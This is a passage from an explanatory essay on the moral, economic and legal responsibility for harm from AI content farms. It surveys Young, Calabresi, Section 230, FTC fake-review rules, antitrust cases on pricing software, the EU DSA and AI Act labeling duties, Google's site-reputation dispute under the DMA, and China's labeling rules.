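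Young proposed four considerations for deciding how much someone should do: their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organize with others. A search company has a lot of power, and large advertisers can organize through their trade association. Honest publishers have little power but a strong interest in change. Young included victims among those who share the duty, so readers would share it too.

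In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's reluctance to assign blame. Someone who has a duty to help change a system and does nothing for years has failed in that duty and seems blameworthy. By this reasoning, an ad exchange that first learned about AI content farms in 2023 has a weaker excuse for inaction in 2026 than it had then.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

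Some economists and legal scholars ask who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an approach Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law makes this "cheapest cost avoider" pay for the harm, they have a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the damage. This keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

Suppose a content farm's articles will do $10,000 of damage over 200,000 visits. The publisher could prevent it by spending $500 on fact-checking, a platform could demote the articles for $2,000, and a model developer could detect the operation for $6,000. If readers spent 10 cents' worth of time checking the article on each visit, they would lose $20,000. The publisher is the obvious party to hold responsible because it can prevent the damage most cheaply. But if a court can find the publisher and collect the money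 only one time in 50, the publisher expects to pay $200 in damages and has no financial reason to spend $500 on checking. The platform is then the party that can prevent the damage most cheaply among those the law can reach.

This approach can put the burden on someone who did nothing wrong. It also depends on prices that nobody has measured for content farms. A company facing liability may also remove legitimate pages to protect itself.

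### Where the views disagree

The four approaches all place a heavy burden on platforms, but for different reasons. Thompson would ask what particular managers knew. A platform can't easily argue that its actions make no difference, because one ranking decision affects thousands of sites. Young would point to the platform's power and profits. Calabresi would make the platform responsible for preventing the harm even if it had done nothing wrong, provided it could do so cheaply.

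They disagree more about model developers. By Kagan's reasoning, refusing a farm's request does little good if the owner can switch to another model for a few cents. Thompson would not accept that as an excuse for knowingly helping. Young would want developers to agree on common standards, since none of them can solve the problem alone. Calabresi's answer would vary by task. Marking every picture a model makes costs its developer less than inspecting them would cost millions of readers, but the developer cannot easily tell whether a request for a recipe comes from a farm.

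Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, suggest that companies providing AI should be responsible for potential harm to society. In their review of 86 documents, they found that large-scale risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. Unclear responsibility was one of the 50 sources of risk they listed. They did not judge how plausible each risk was, so the review can't show how much of the harm these companies should be responsible for.

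### American law: who created the words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law generally protects a search engine that lists a content farm and a social network that hosts the farm's posts, but it does not protect the farm's owner from liability for the farm's own articles.

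It is less clear whether Section 230 protects text that an AI service generates. The statute doesn't protect anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose chatbot invents an accusation seems to fit that description, but it could argue that a close summary of somebody else's page is more like a search result. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

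Courts have had few chances to settle the question. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected Mark Walters, a radio host, with embezzlement. The court relied on ordinary defamation law, so its ruling does little to clarify Section 230.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230, but other appeals courts have held that the law protects recommendations. If more courts adopted the reasoning in *Anderson*, platforms could face more lawsuits over the farms they promote.

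Even without Section 230, a reader would need a legal claim, and bad advice often doesn't provide one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Readers of an untested recipe would face a similar obstacle. A lawsuit is even less suited to the harm from 100,000 accurate but repetitive articles, because publishing any one of them wrongs no one in particular.

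### Fake reviews and the tools that write them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has a more specific rule against fake reviews. Since October 2024, businesses have faced penalties of more than $50,000 per violation for writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The rule covers reviews written with AI. It also bans businesses from buying reviews they knew or should have known were fake, and from passing off review sites they control as independent.

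The last provision would apply to a bicycle maker that secretly ran its own ranking site. It applies less clearly if the maker pays an outside network, although the FTC can use its general power against deceptive business practices. A fake chef on a recipe page is usually outside the review rule because the page isn't reviewing a product. Platforms that only host other people's reviews are largely exempt.

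The FTC has changed its position on companies that sell writing tools. In 2024, it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce false reviews, because the tool added specific details that customers had not supplied. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering its review generator. Two commissioners objected that the tool also had honest uses and that the agency had not shown that customers posted the false reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC canceled the order, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

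Regulators can enforce the fake-review rule against each dishonest business without proving that it caused the general decline in trust, so the rule is useful even when many businesses use fake reviews. But investigators still have to find those businesses one at a time, and the rule does nothing about honest reviews that become hard to find among thousands of others.

### Pricing software without an agreement

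American antitrust law is hard to apply to harm that arises without coordination. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors do not violate it by watching one another's prices and independently deciding not to undercut them. If two pricing programs learned to retaliate against price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, customers could pay close to monopoly prices without any company violating Section 1.

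In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. A lower court found no plausible agreement among the hotels, because they had adopted the software at different times, were free to reject its recommendations, and had not pooled confidential information through it. On appeal, the guests argued that the hotels' separate license agreements were themselves unlawful, but the appeals court rejected that argument.

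RealPage, whose software recommends rents, faced a stronger case because it used private data from competing landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and reached a proposed settlement with it in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and would require any such data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. This remedy changes the information one supplier gives many landlords, so investigators do not have to uncover a secret meeting between landlords.

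In October 2025, New York enacted a law on rental software that combines information from several landlords and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the software's recommendations is treated as having joined an unlawful agreement, even without contacting another landlord. But independent programs that use only public prices could still learn to keep rents high without violating the law.

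### Europe's duty to look at the whole platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to addressing harm that no single actor causes. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must regularly assess the *systemic risks* that arise from their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, group these risks into four categories:

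- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors, including serious physical and mental harm

Platforms must consider how their recommendation and advertising systems, and automated manipulation by users, contribute to these risks. If a thousand separate content farms publish false health articles, a platform must still examine why its own system keeps showing them.

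The duty covers only the four categories of risk. Large numbers of bad dinner recipes probably fall outside all of them, while invented advice about skin cancer might come under public health. Smaller platforms are exempt, as are ad exchanges that aren't part of a large platform. The DSA also has no general definition of systemic risk, which leaves platforms room to negotiate over what they must fix. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who worry that the lack of a definition also exposes regulators to political pressure.

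Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for a systemic risk: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and connections that allow harm to spread unpredictably. Content farms clearly meet the criterion of scale if they affect millions of searches. Lost trust may count as collective harm. The evidence for irreversibility is weaker, since Google's Panda update quickly reduced traffic to earlier content farms.

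### Why the AI Act looks at the model

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act imposes extra duties on the developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

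The small Llama model in *Moloch's Bargain* is far below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. With eight billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. A farm could write its articles with many models like this one, none of which would trigger the extra duties.

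Even the provider of a model above the threshold might have no such duty concerning content farms. Hacker and colleagues consider several ways to read "specific to" and reluctantly conclude that a risk probably counts as systemic only if advanced models make it significantly worse than older models do. Older models can already write the kind of dubious articles that content farms publish. A harm could also stop counting as systemic as ordinary models catch up, even if it remained just as common.

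Uuk and colleagues quote a passage from the law's introductory text that includes the spread of false content among possible systemic risks. But the accompanying code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, concentrates on a narrower set of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could cover some influence campaigns, but it does not describe an ordinary recipe farm well.

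Hacker and colleagues want the law to decide which risks are systemic separately from which developers should have extra duties. Lawmakers could then spare small developers those duties without implying that their models can't contribute to large harms. They also want regulators to study AI and platforms together, since a platform can spread one model's error to millions of people. That approach would suit content farms better, because the harm they cause depends on both the writing and the ranking.

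### What Europe now requires on labels

The AI Act's labeling duties, in Article 50, took effect on August 2, 2026, and do not depend on a model's size. Companies that provide generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video it produces. An amending law, dated July 27 in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add the mark. That grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Anthropic had already explained how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

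The Act separately requires *deployers*, the people and businesses that use the AI professionally, to label deepfakes, as well as AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), for example, a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease needs a label, but a fantasy novel does not, and neither does an ordinary product description that makes no claims about health, safety or sustainability.

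AutoBait's slideshow about skin changes would therefore probably need a label if the operators expected Europeans to read it, but a recipe with no health claims probably wouldn't. A fake chef who looks like Emily Blunt may count as a deepfake because she resembles a real person. It is less clear whether a wholly invented grandmother would count.

Text is exempt from the label if a person has properly reviewed it, or an editor has exercised real control over it, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spell-check or a review by a second AI model is not enough. The name and contact details of the responsible person or organization should be easy to find. This is a practical answer to Thompson's problem, because a publisher that wants to avoid the label has to identify someone who will answer for the article.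 A company remains responsible when it hires freelancers to run the AI.

Platforms that only distribute other people's AI content are not deployers, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label it. Under the DSA, however, a very large platform may have to mark deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not they were made with AI.

The penalties are small for small farms. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two. A farm with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000. If it had a 5 percent chance of being caught, its expected fine would be no more than €750.

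Complying may not cost a content farm much either, because it can just add a line at the top of each article. Readers see that line only after they click, when the farm may already have sold the page's ads. Labels could still make readers less likely to act on the advice, but they wouldn't reduce the space that 100,000 articles take up in search results.

Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. It is too early to judge how well they will enforce the rules. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12*, reports a scan of 37,768 ad files from Meta in which only two of the 3,379 flagged as AI disclosed it. This suggests that voluntary disclosure is rare. It doesn't show that the advertisers broke European law, since many ads don't need a label.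 Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the rules can improve transparency but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

### When a platform's remedy is itself under investigation

The EU can also restrict how a platform fights spam. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's policy on *site reputation abuse*, in which an outsider publishes pages on a trusted site to benefit from its ranking. For example, a coupon seller might rent a section of a newspaper's website. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest technology companies. It was concerned that Google was penalizing a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*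 (2025). Google said the policy was necessary to stop manipulation.

Google partly conceded. Since August 30, 2026, penalties that its staff impose under this policy have no longer affected searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) states that the company may instead separate the rented section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own. Publishers can also take some disputes to mediation. Google repeated its concern that applying the DMA too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to search quality.

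A demotion pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, whereas separation only removes the advantage of its host's reputation. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the result may be similar for a coupon section that relied entirely on that reputation. But Google hasn't specified how long separation takes, and a cheap page can earn back its cost in the meantime. A page might also rank well in Berlin and barely appear in results in Boston.

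The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who welcomed the change as the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalized publishers. The Commission will monitor the new arrangement and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for violating the Digital Markets Act.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Google can act against many operators at once, which makes it a natural choice for the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But it also competes with publishers for advertising money, and a mistaken penalty can cost a newspaper income that pays for reporting. Separation seems a sensible compromise, since it removes the benefit of a borrowed reputation without punishing the rest of the site. The change doesn't affect Google's other spam policies, including the one against publishing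 pages in bulk to manipulate rankings.

### China's chain of labels

China's labeling rules give platforms a larger role than Article 50 does. Since September 1, 2025, AI services have had to add hidden marks to the data in the files they generate, and visible labels to many kinds of text, images, audio and video. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then have to check what users upload and choose among three notices:

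- The content is AI-generated, if the file contains a hidden mark.
- It may be AI-generated, if the user declares it but the platform can't find a mark.
- It is suspected to be AI-generated, if there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI.

The rules forbid people from maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so. A user can ask an AI service for output without a visible label, but the service must explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

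Involving several parties gives some protection when one of them fails. If a farm removes its label, the platform may still find the hidden mark. But a platform that relies on other signs can wrongly label human work, and an open-weight model on a farm's own computer may add no mark.

These duties apply to a whole chain of companies, but they concern where each item came from, not whether it is accurate or how many items are published. The Chinese network that promoted a bicycle maker was still publishing a year after the rules took effect. Even a correct AI label on one of its rankings would not reveal that the winner had paid for first place.
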